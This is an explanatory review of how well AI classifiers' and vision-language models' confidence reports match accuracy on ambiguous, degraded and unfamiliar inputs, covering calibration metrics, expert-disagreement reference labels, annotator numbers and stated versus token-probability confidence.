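# How reliable AI classifiers' confidence reports are on ambiguous inputs

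## Confidence reports and the kinds of ambiguous input

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, or online posts into abusive and acceptable. Most classifiers can give a number along with the label, such as "malignant, 90%". This number, or sometimes a phrase such as "fairly sure", is a confidence report, an estimate of how likely the label is to be right. People tend to take it at face value. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who sees 90% beside a malignant lesion and may scale back the follow-up, and a content moderator who may take irreversible action on a toxicity score of 99%. Whether they should rely on the number depends on how the classifier produced it and on the kind of input.

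### From raw scores to percentages

A neural network classifier ends by computing a raw score, called a logit, for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into numbers that look like probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each result by their sum, which makes them add up to 1.

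Say a lesion photograph gets a logit of 2.0 for malignant and 0.5 for benign. The value for malignant is then

e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82

and benign gets the remaining 0.18. The classifier reports "malignant, 82%".

Doubling both logits, to 4.0 and 1.0, leaves the label the same but raises the confidence from 82% to 95%, so a network can report higher confidence just because its scores are scaled up. The confidence depends only on the difference between the logits, so scores of −7.0 and −8.5 also give 82%, although both are very low. The percentages always add up to 100 across the known categories, however badly the input fits any of them.

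The softmax calculation uses no record of right and wrong answers, so its output can be read as a frequency of being right only if someone checks that it matches one. Training adjusts the network to give the correct label a high probability on the training examples, and a large network can go on raising that probability after it already labels every example correctly. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives this memorisation as the usual explanation for overconfidence, but also cites work in which simple models with few parameters and plenty of data were overconfident, so size can't be the only cause. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates overconfidence with two test photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence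 and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

Newer systems called vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text, so a user can prompt them for a confidence score. The number in the reply is the model's stated confidence, while its internal confidence is computed from its output probabilities. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, collected both from Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, by prompting for an answer plus a whole number from 0 to 100 and separately averaging the probabilities of the words in the answer. The model generates the stated number like any other text, and that number doesn't have to match the internal confidence.

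### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence reports can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. In a perfectly calibrated system, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

If a system reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not discriminate between right and wrong answers. Confidence can also discriminate perfectly while being badly calibrated, as when a system gets only 70% of its answers right but reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one.

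Something close to the constant 90% occurs in real data. Ferdous tested models on four-option questions about 100 photographs of food, each shown in a clean version and with six kinds of damage at three strengths, which makes 1,900 predictions per model. For the small version of Qwen2-VL, stated confidence was better calibrated than internal confidence, differing from accuracy by only about 1 percentage point on average, compared with about 5. But stated confidence was nearly useless for picking out mistakes, because it hardly moved from a value near the model's overall accuracy of 90%. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it ranked the two correctly with a probability of only 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. For internal confidence, the probability was 0.95 on the same predictions. The study covers one model family and 100 images, so the exact figures shouldn't be generalized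 far, though the mechanism doesn't depend on the model family or the images.

A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, the ConvNeXt model reached 86.2% accuracy with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 9.4 points, while the older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with a gap of 3.8. It also finds that current image models tend to be underconfident on familiar kinds of image, whereas the older complaint was overconfidence. So one can't assume that a reported 80% is too high or too low without measuring that particular model's calibration.

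Calibration is also a property of a whole set of answers. A classifier might report 80% confidence on every image in a test set where half the images are clear and half are ambiguous. If it gets all the clear images right and 60% of the ambiguous ones, it is right 80% of the time overall, as reported, but its confidence is 20 points too high on the ambiguous images. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about a patient, who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case and cares much less about how reliable the test is on average.

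### Three things people mean by "unclear"

An *ambiguous input* is one for which the available evidence supports more than one label, so competent judges may disagree. The standard example is a photograph of a lesion that some dermatologists call benign and others malignant. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input x as truly ambiguous if P(c | x), the true probability of label c given x, is above zero for more than one c. This definition doesn't depend on any classifier, so an image that a badly trained network can't classify reliably may still be unambiguous.

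Ideally, a classifier would divide its confidence on an ambiguous input among the possible labels in proportion to the evidence for each. If 60% of qualified dermatologists would call a lesion malignant, one reasonable view is that the classifier should report about 60% confidence in malignancy, and that a report of 97% is wrong even if the lesion later proves malignant. Whether expert votes are the right standard is a separate question. Some evidence suggests that people and AI models find the same images difficult. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that dermatologists were less accurate on lesion images that AI models had misclassified than on a control group, and agreed less with one another. This suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the images, although selecting images by AI error would also select any with mistaken reference labels, and correct diagnoses of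 those images would be scored as errors.

A *degraded input* would be clear without blur, darkness, compression or similar damage. It has a definite answer that anyone could see in a better picture. In Ferdous's darkest condition, at 15% of normal brightness with added noise, the small model's accuracy fell to 60% and a larger one's to 80%, on photographs that both had handled well when clean. Ideally, reported confidence falls as the evidence disappears, preferably with a prompt to take the picture again. Slight damage that leaves the answer legible should lower it little or not at all. In all the low-light conditions, even the larger model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

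An *out-of-distribution input* is a kind of input that the training data did not contain, such as an object from a category the classifier never learned. No division of confidence among the known labels is correct for such an input. Softmax outputs must sum to 100%, so a network trained only on cats and dogs has to divide 100% between those two labels even when it receives a picture of a toaster. Ideally, the system would separately signal that the question doesn't apply or that it has no basis for an answer. Weiss and colleagues imagine a more realistic case, in which an ultrasound image shows a patient's implant. The training set hardly covers such images, and a cancer classifier could mistake the implant for something relevant. A human expert would not have that problem and should label the image.

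The boundaries between these kinds of input are not sharp. A degraded photograph becomes ambiguous when it is so dark that the remaining pixels fit several dishes equally well, and unfamiliar damage can push an image outside the training data. Still, the distinction shows up in measurements. Weiss and colleagues generated images halfway between two handwritten digits, trained digit classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous examples, and tested how well low softmax confidence distinguished problem images from ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 for ambiguous digits, 0.78 for corrupted digits and 0.79 for pictures of clothing. The score for corrupted digits understates softmax's performance a little, because some of those digits are presumably still easy to read and deserve high confidence, but a digit classifier should not be confident about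 any picture of clothing.

The good result on ambiguous digits also depended on having ambiguous digits in the training set. The classifier's top two categories matched the two digits blended into the image 95% of the time after training on both clean and ambiguous digits, but 32% of the time after training on clean digits alone. A network trained without ambiguous images may not represent ambiguity well, and such images are also partly unfamiliar to it.

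Low confidence doesn't prove ambiguity either. Weiss and colleagues inspected by hand the 300 images in a standard digit test set on which a classifier spread its probabilities most widely. They judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous. The rest were either unrecognisable as digits or ordinary digits that the model handled badly.

### What further evidence could settle

Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even with full knowledge of the task, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of each. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. Ambiguous inputs mostly involve aleatoric uncertainty, while out-of-distribution inputs mostly involve epistemic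 uncertainty.

A single softmax output does not distinguish between these kinds of ambiguous input. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that one predicted distribution expresses uncertainty about the outcome but none about the distribution itself. A common solution is to train several models and compare their predictions. Suppose two models both give one lesion 50/50, but on another lesion one gives 100/0 and the other 0/100. The average is 50/50 for both lesions, but on the first both models rate the two answers as equally likely, while on the second they give opposite answers with full confidence.

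The usual formula captures this with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, which for two categories runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (50/50):

entropy of the average = average of the entropies + remainder

The average of the entropies estimates the aleatoric part of the total, and the remainder estimates the epistemic part. The total is 1 for both lesions, but by this estimate it is entirely aleatoric for the first and entirely epistemic for the second.

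These estimates become less reliable far from the training data. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) found that the entropy of a single network's softmax output was high for ambiguous digits, as it should be. For unfamiliar images, it could be anywhere from low to high, depending on which of several networks trained on the same data was used. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating groups of models, adds a reason. In a common type of network, the logits grow roughly linearly as the input moves away from anything familiar, so the softmax output typically drifts towards 0% or 100%, and an extreme value may mean only that the input is unfamiliar.

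Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the available evidence. If dermatologists disagree about a lesion and the photograph is the only evidence, training on more photographs won't settle the diagnosis, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. A biopsy would settle it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show more generally that two categories that overlap on one measurement can separate cleanly when a second is added, although the learning problem becomes harder and needs more data. JUCAL offers the rule of thumb that more training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more measurements per example reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The second half holds only on average, because an extra measurement can reveal that a case is less clear than it looked. For example, a small flat on sale for $10 million looks almost certain not to sell, but the odds may be closer to even if it turns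 out to be a Park Avenue penthouse.

Whether more data would reduce uncertainty depends on which data is added. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a toy problem. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, every example has the same label, which was decided by a single hidden coin toss. Uncertainty about a case in the second region is epistemic, since anybody who knew the result of the toss would have none. A million more examples from the first region would not reduce it, but one example from the second would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more of the same data would reduce and the kind that only data from somewhere else would reduce. A hospital could be in a similar position if all its training photographs came from one camera and it then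 started using another.

The choice of model makes the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty even less clear. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, point out that when a model is too simple for its task, some error remains even with unlimited data. They note that some researchers classify this error as aleatoric and others as epistemic. JUCAL responds that the conflict disappears with sufficiently flexible models. That seems right in theory, but it is little help to someone who can't check how flexible their finished system is.

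Users need to know whether they can act on the confidence reported for a particular input more than they need to know which kind of ambiguity it has. Suppose a lesion classifier returns 60%. If the photograph is sharp and experts would also disagree about it, 60% may be a fair summary of what the picture shows, and a biopsy is the sensible next step. If the photograph is too dark, the sensible next step is to take another. If it shows a tattoo, the 60% is meaningless. A good record on last year's test images supports acting on the number only if today's photograph is of the same kind, and the user can't tell that from the number alone.

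## Setting reference labels when experts disagree

To check whether answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, a tester has to decide what counts as right. On ambiguous inputs, the same confidence report can pass or fail depending on that decision. Suppose a classifier reports "malignant, 70%" for a photograph of a lesion. Seven of ten dermatologists who look at the photograph call the lesion malignant, three call it benign, and a biopsy later shows that it was benign. The classifier's label is wrong according to the biopsy but matches the voted label, which is the one most annotators chose. Its 70% confidence also exactly matches the annotator distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label.

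### What speaks for each reference

A label based on a later outcome, such as a biopsy result or the patient's health two years on, is closest to what the patient wants to know, and it doesn't depend on how anyone read the photograph. A single biopsy can't show whether 70% was the right confidence for one lesion, but biopsies of many lesions given 70% can show whether that number was right for the group. The main drawback is that outcomes are scarce and unevenly collected. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so a test set of biopsied lesions contains few that looked harmless to everyone, and calibration measured on it may not hold for ordinary patients.

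The voted label needs only a few annotators per input and works with all the usual measures. It loses little information when nearly all annotators agree. But it discards the margin, so a vote of 51 to 49 gives the same label as one of 100 to 0.

Using the distribution of annotators' labels as the reference preserves how closely they were split, but it requires many more labels per input. The distribution also measures opinion, which can differ from how often the label is correct. For example, 70% of dermatologists might call a lesion malignant when only 40% of such lesions are, if dermatologists prefer to err on the side of caution.

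The choice of reference also determines what the confidence number means. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that researchers sometimes read a classifier's probability as the chance that its answer is right and sometimes as the share of people who would choose that label. They recommend using the classifier's distribution to represent human variation and estimating model error separately. Separating the two would be clearer, but a system that shows its user only one number can't report both, so the tester has to pick the meaning that fits how people will use the number.

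### Disagreement with and without a fact behind it

A lesion is either malignant or not, so when dermatologists disagree about whether one is, some of them are wrong. The same is true of many photographs of objects. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes an image from CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs with about 50 human labels each. The image presumably shows a deer, as the dataset's label says, but its annotators did not agree at all and could not recover that label.

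Other tasks may have no single correct answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, asked people to read a sentence and judge whether a second statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one example, the sentence describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Of 100 annotators, 50 chose "definitely correct" and 50 chose "neither". No later event could settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how strictly one reads "falling to safety". A label chosen by vote would be arbitrary, and the 50/50 split is the best available description of the right answer.

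The two situations call for different statistical methods. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) separates methods that treat annotators as error-prone observers of a hidden true label from methods that aim to match the label distribution. The first kind suits lesions. Kohli (2026) warns in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that modeling annotators as if there were one true label discards information about how they disagree.

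Instructions to annotators can move a task from one situation to the other. Baan, Fernández and colleagues cite a distinction between descriptive annotation, which invites people to record their own beliefs, and prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one consistent belief. Under a platform rule that any post containing a certain slur is abusive, a moderator who lets one through has made a mistake. But if moderators are asked whether a post feels abusive, a minority vote is as valid as any other. Even detailed rules leave some cases undecided, and votes on those cases are descriptive even when the instructions are prescriptive.

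### How voted labels mis-score a perfect model

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, seem to have been the first to spell out what happens to calibration here. Take 1,000 images on each of which 70% of annotators choose one label and 30% another. A model that reproduces the annotator distribution exactly reports 0.70 for the more popular label. The voted label is always the more popular one, so the model is right 1,000 times out of 1,000. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, comes out as

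ECE = |1.00 − 0.70| = 0.30

which is terrible. A model that reported 1.00 on every image would get a perfect ECE of 0, although three annotators in ten reject each of its answers.

The same thing happens on real data. Baan, Aziz and colleagues used sentence pairs with 100 votes each and scored an "oracle" that returns the share of annotators who chose each label. Its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier, got a better ECE of 0.14 even though it matched the label with the most votes on only 74% of the pairs.

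The 0.30 is correct if confidence is supposed to be the probability that an answer matches the panel's majority. The oracle always matches the majority, so by that standard it is underconfident. But few people who see "malignant, 70%" want to know how a panel would vote, and tuning a model to do well on this measure will push its confidence towards 100% on the inputs where experts are split.

### Comparing distributions or drawing labels

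Baan, Aziz and colleagues propose dropping the right-or-wrong comparison and measuring, for each input, how far the model's distribution is from the annotators'. Their main measure is half the sum of the absolute differences. If annotators split 70/20/10 over three labels and the model gives 90/5/5, the distance is

(0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.20

A perfect match scores 0, so the oracle does too. The paper also compares how spread out the two distributions are and counts how often the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the annotators.

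The average distance for RoBERTa was 0.26, and a standard correction that cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 only reduced the distance to 0.22. For comparison, the researchers simulated a realistic best case by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each pair and treating the resulting shares as predictions. RoBERTa's errors were far larger than the errors of these simulated predictions, with or without the correction. The comparison somewhat favors the simulated predictions, because the 20 votes are also among the 100 used to score them.

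Tao and colleagues reply that calibration can still work if the reference label is drawn at random from the annotator distribution. On the 70/30 images, a drawn label matches the popular answer 70% of the time, so reporting 0.70 gives an ECE of about 0 and reporting 1.00 gives 0.30. Tao and colleagues average over 100 draws per input. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) had already described correctness on subjective tasks as a single observation from the crowd. Changing the reference label can reverse whether a correction appears to help. In Tao and colleagues' toy dataset, a correction fitted to voted labels lowered ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% on voted labels but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% on drawn labels.

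Drawing labels keeps the familiar meaning of a confidence report but checks only averages. Suppose annotators split 90/10 on half the images and 50/50 on the rest, and a model reports 0.70 on all of them. Drawn labels match its answers 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0. The input-by-input distance is 0.20 on every image, which shows that the model can't tell the clear images from the ambiguous ones. Tao and colleagues also report measures that compare the distributions directly, and a tester with enough votes should use them too.

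They call the drawn label the "true label", which is misleading for a lesion, since it is one randomly chosen expert's opinion and a biopsy could contradict it. Their skin-lesion experiments use simulated opinions, because no public study gave several readers' diagnoses for each image in their main lesion dataset. They generated nine artificial annotators per image from typical rates of confusion between diagnoses, so an obvious melanoma and a puzzling one get votes from the same distribution.

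### CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets with unusually many votes per input. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, CIFAR-10H, which adds human judgements to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. The researchers recruited 2,571 online workers, who each labelled 200 images by choosing one of the ten categories for each. Every 20 trials an obvious image appeared as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these. The remaining workers provided 511,400 judgements, an average of 51 per image, with a range of 47 to 63.

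Peterson and colleagues chose such small images partly because people rarely disagree about sharp ones. Much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H therefore comes from missing detail, which makes many of the inputs degraded as well as ambiguous.

Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 votes on each of 4,645 items. Of these, 3,113 are sentence pairs from two existing datasets, SNLI and MNLI, chosen because only three of the original five annotators had agreed on them. ChaosNLI is therefore a poor guide to how common disagreement is in ordinary text. The other 1,532 items come from a related task in which people choose the more likely of two explanations.

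With 100 votes instead of five, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. For example, three of the original five annotators had accepted that a woman wearing headphones on a bench was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators judged that the sentence didn't give enough information to tell.

Even 100 votes don't always settle the majority label. Nie and colleagues had a new panel of 100 people label 200 of the pairs from each source, and its majority matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. The two panels' vote distributions were close overall, with a distance of 0.06 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.22 for the models they tested. The vote shares were therefore fairly stable, but the majority label sometimes changed, which is a good reason to distrust error counts on contested inputs.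 These inputs also produce a disproportionate share of the errors. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of severity ratings for cyberbullying comments, found an error rate 1.9 times higher on comments where no severity level got at least four of five votes.

### How many annotators are enough

The standard error of a share p estimated from n independent annotators is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true share of 0.70, it is

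√(0.21/10) ≈ 0.14 with 10 annotators
√(0.21/50) ≈ 0.065 with 50

With 10 annotators, an image that 70% of people would call a cat can easily come out at 56% or 84%. Smaller panels are less reliable. Three annotators would agree unanimously on 37% of such images, making them look unambiguous, and a majority of five would choose the wrong label 16% of the time. Khurana and colleagues note that most language datasets have only three to five labels per item.

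This noise makes good models look worse than they are. If annotators truly split 70/30 and a model assigns exactly those probabilities, its average distance from the observed vote shares is about 0.11 with 10 annotators and 0.05 with 50. Testers need to report this expected distance alongside the one they measure.

More votes help most when the aim is to tell which inputs are ambiguous. On ChaosNLI, Kohli found that the spread of votes in a small sample correlated with the spread in all 100 at 0.44 for three votes, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) measured a different quantity, polarization between groups of annotators, and also found that gains in reliability became small after about 20 annotators per item. For comparing individual inputs, 20 to 50 annotators per input seems a sensible target.

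Measuring calibration against drawn labels takes far fewer labels per input, because the errors average out across inputs. With one randomly assigned annotator for each of a thousand 70/30 images, the measured accuracy has a standard error of only 0.014. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites a similar result for comparisons between models, where under particular assumptions a large budget is better spent on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones.

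### Careless votes and shared mistakes

Annotators may disagree because some of them weren't paying attention, in which case their votes may not be worth matching. Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement as a test of quality. Instead, they tested workers on items that more than 95% of an earlier group had labelled the same way. About 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI task failed an entry test of five such items. After the entry test, one item in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked workers who fell below 75% on the checks or missed four in a row.

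The checks also show how much disagreement carelessness could explain. Accepted workers got about 92% of the easy items right, so a 92/8 split may reflect no real ambiguity, but a 50/50 split is far too even for carelessness to explain.

Asking the same annotators to review the labels later can also help separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that the same annotators judged the pooled labels and explanations two months later, without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejects their own explanation in the second round probably made a mistake in the first. If the others accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose, the label probably reflects a legitimate reading.

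It also helps to record which label each expert chose. A 50/50 split may come from every expert being torn, or from two groups that are each unanimous but disagree with each other. Baan, Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that one pooled distribution can misrepresent both groups.

Unanimous mistakes are harder to find, because extra votes from the same population will repeat them. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to flag suspect images in six dermatology test sets, then asked several dermatologists to confirm the problems, which included wrong labels (*Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*). This catches slips in the original labelling but would miss errors that dermatologists share. To find those, the tester needs biopsies or follow-up on at least a sample of cases, including some that looked harmless. The tester can then group these cases by vote share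 and check whether lesions that, say, 70% of experts called malignant are malignant about 70% of the time. If only 40% are, a classifier that matches the experts' vote shares perfectly will still overstate the patient's risk.

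## Obtaining a confidence value from the system

Besides reference labels, a tester needs a confidence value for every answer. One system can supply several values for the same answer, and they often differ. Which values a tester can get depends on their access to the system. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can read every probability it computes, while a chatbot customer may see only text.

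| Confidence value | Access | Extra cost per input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top softmax probability | Output probabilities of a conventional classifier | None |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities of a vision-language model | None |
| Probability of "yes" to "is this answer correct?" | Token probabilities of a vision-language model | One short call |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more words of output |
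| Agreement among repeated samples | Text only, with randomness switched on | One full call per extra sample |
| Disagreement among several models | Several trained models or several services | One call per extra model, plus any training |

### Reading the output probabilities

For a conventional classifier, the usual confidence value is the top softmax probability, such as the 82% in "malignant, 82%". Obtaining it requires no extra computation. The probabilities of the other labels are worth saving too, because a comparison with an annotator distribution uses all of them.

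A vision-language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary, and the software running the model can save the probability of the token it chose. The tester then picks out the tokens that make up the answer, leaving aside any explanation around it, and combines their probabilities into one number. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, takes the mean:

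c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t is the probability of token t given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it.

The mean of the token probabilities can be high even when the system is unsure of the label. Suppose the name of a dish takes three tokens, with probabilities 0.40, 0.99 and 0.99. Only the first token was in doubt, since the other two follow almost automatically from it. The mean is 0.79, but the probability of the whole name is the product of the three, about 0.39. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) points out, however, that the product shrinks with every token, so labels with long names tend to get low confidence.

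If every label starts with a different token, the probability at that first token avoids both problems. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) used this method with MedGemma and Gemma-3, two 27-billion-parameter models that sorted microscope images of bowel tissue into nine classes. The probabilities of the nine class names were rescaled to add up to 1. However, the remote service running the models returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and for Gemma-3 these covered fewer than seven of the nine classes on average. When a class is missing from the list, rescaling makes the others look more likely than they are.

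Another option is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probabilities of the two possible replies:

c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This takes a second call, but the length of the label no longer matters.

### Asking for a number

Obtaining a stated confidence value requires only a prompt that asks for it and a script that extracts the number from the reply, without access to the model's probabilities. This method doesn't work reliably with every model. Ferdous tried three wordings on SmolVLM, an open model of about 2 billion parameters, and got a usable number in one of fifteen attempts.

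Early research on text-only models reached conflicting results. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models tuned on human feedback could state confidence values that were better calibrated than those obtained by sampling their answers. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that stated confidence was too high, mostly between 80 and 100, and that agreement among sampled answers worked better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) recounts both findings and shows that the measurement method can change which value looks better, even on the same answers. The models in the early studies are now several generations old, so the disagreement is mainly of historical interest.

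Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested stated confidence on hand-drawn sketches, which are often ambiguous. Five amateur artists had 20 seconds for each drawing. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, asked 164 people to say what 20 of the sketches showed, and put ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash through the same game 30 times each in May and June 2024. Everyone rated each guess from 0% to 100% and estimated their total score before and after the round. The averages, out of 20, were:

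| | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

After playing, the people's estimates moved slightly closer to the truth, while the estimates of both chatbots moved well away from it.

The ratings of individual sketches were much better than these totals suggest. The error-detection AUROC, the probability of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one, was 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.79 for people. Gemini got 0.74, but based on only about 28 right guesses out of 600. Both chatbots are now more than two years old, so their scores may not apply to current ones. Still, the gap between the individual ratings and the totals is a good reason to ask about each answer separately and to ignore a chatbot's estimate of its overall performance. In Bittel's *AI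 Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university news article about the study, Cash recommends asking chatbots how confident they are about important answers, because low stated confidence is a good sign that an answer can't be trusted.

A confidence value helps people decide which answers to check only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* reports how confident ChatGPT and Gemini were in their own readings of ECGs. ChatGPT's confidence averaged 75.1% on correct readings and 72.7% on wrong ones. Gemini's averaged 93.9% and 92.7%, so a doctor could learn almost nothing from these values about which readings to check.

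### Both values on the same photographs

Ferdous compared stated and internal confidence on the same answers from SmolVLM and the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. The set-up matches that of *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous's other paper on Qwen2-VL, with four-option questions about 100 food photographs, here from the Food101 collection. Ferdous tested the photographs clean and with six kinds of damage (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation, and shrinking followed by enlarging), each at three strengths, which gave 19 conditions and 3,800 answers in total.

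Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its AUROC was mostly between 0.39 and 0.69. It was 0.88 to 1.00 under compression and in one blur condition, but the model made only one to five mistakes in each of those. The mean token probability reached 0.92 to 0.99 in most conditions and 0.82 to 0.91 under glare. For SmolVLM, only internal confidence was available. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and several of those values were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

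The 3,800 answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each condition has only about 100 photographs and few errors. Ferdous highlights four conditions in which the confidence intervals for Qwen2-VL's stated confidence and token probability don't overlap, but the model was 99% accurate in all four, so each comparison depends on roughly one mistake. The same results include better evidence from heavy blur, heavy shrinking and moderate low light, where the model made seven or eight mistakes per condition. In these conditions, stated confidence scored 0.50 to 0.61 and token probability scored 0.92 to 0.96, and the confidence intervals don't overlap either.

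Neither stated confidence nor token probability was reliable in severe low light. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 on clean photographs to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token probability by 0.06. The AUROC of token probability for separating right from wrong answers dropped to 0.62, no better than the 0.68 of stated confidence. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its token probability had an AUROC of 0.54. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, the small model still reached 60% accuracy at the same brightness, so how far accuracy falls probably depends on details such as the prompt and the choice of photographs.

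The prompt may also partly explain the flat stated confidence, as Ferdous acknowledges. Ferdous tried three templates for Qwen2-VL on five photographs and used the only one that produced usable numbers. That template included a worked example with a confidence of 85, which may have pulled the replies towards that value. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it tests degraded inputs more than ambiguous ones. The three wrong options were chosen at random from 100 other dishes, so few photographs would have left a person hesitating between two of the options.

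Larger models can also repeat one confidence value for most inputs. Sinhal and colleagues found that MedGemma stated the same confidence for 96% of tissue images, with an AUROC of 0.50 on one collection and 0.53 on another. Under the same prompt, Gemma-3, the general model from which Google developed MedGemma, used nine different values and reached 0.70. But MedGemma's stated confidence depends heavily on the prompt. In samples of 1,800 images from each collection, a restructured prompt with step-by-step instructions and rules for telling similar tissues apart raised its AUROC to 0.61 and 0.63, while four other versions stayed at about 0.5. A model that gives uninformative confidence values under one prompt may therefore give more informative ones under another.

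For MedGemma, token probabilities were not reliably better than stated confidence. They seemed to work better on the first collection, but the stated number did better on images for which the 20 listed tokens included all nine classes. Both models were also poor at the task, with 41% accuracy for MedGemma and 35% for Gemma-3 on the first collection. Ferdous's advice to use token probability instead of stated confidence is therefore a sensible default for small open models, but it needs checking on each new model and task.

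### Training a model to state better numbers

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, changed the model instead of the prompt. They trained Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, to describe the image, reason towards an answer, and then give two ratings from 0 to 10, one for what it saw and one for its reasoning. With the ratings rescaled to v and r between 0 and 1, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

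c = 2vr / (v + r)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. If v is 0.2 and r is 0.9, c is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. A misread picture should therefore produce low confidence even when the reasoning built on it is sound.

The model was trained with reinforcement learning. It attempts each question several times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt gains a point for a right answer. It loses points for the squared difference between c and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and for the squared difference between v and an automatic estimate of how well the model had seen the image.

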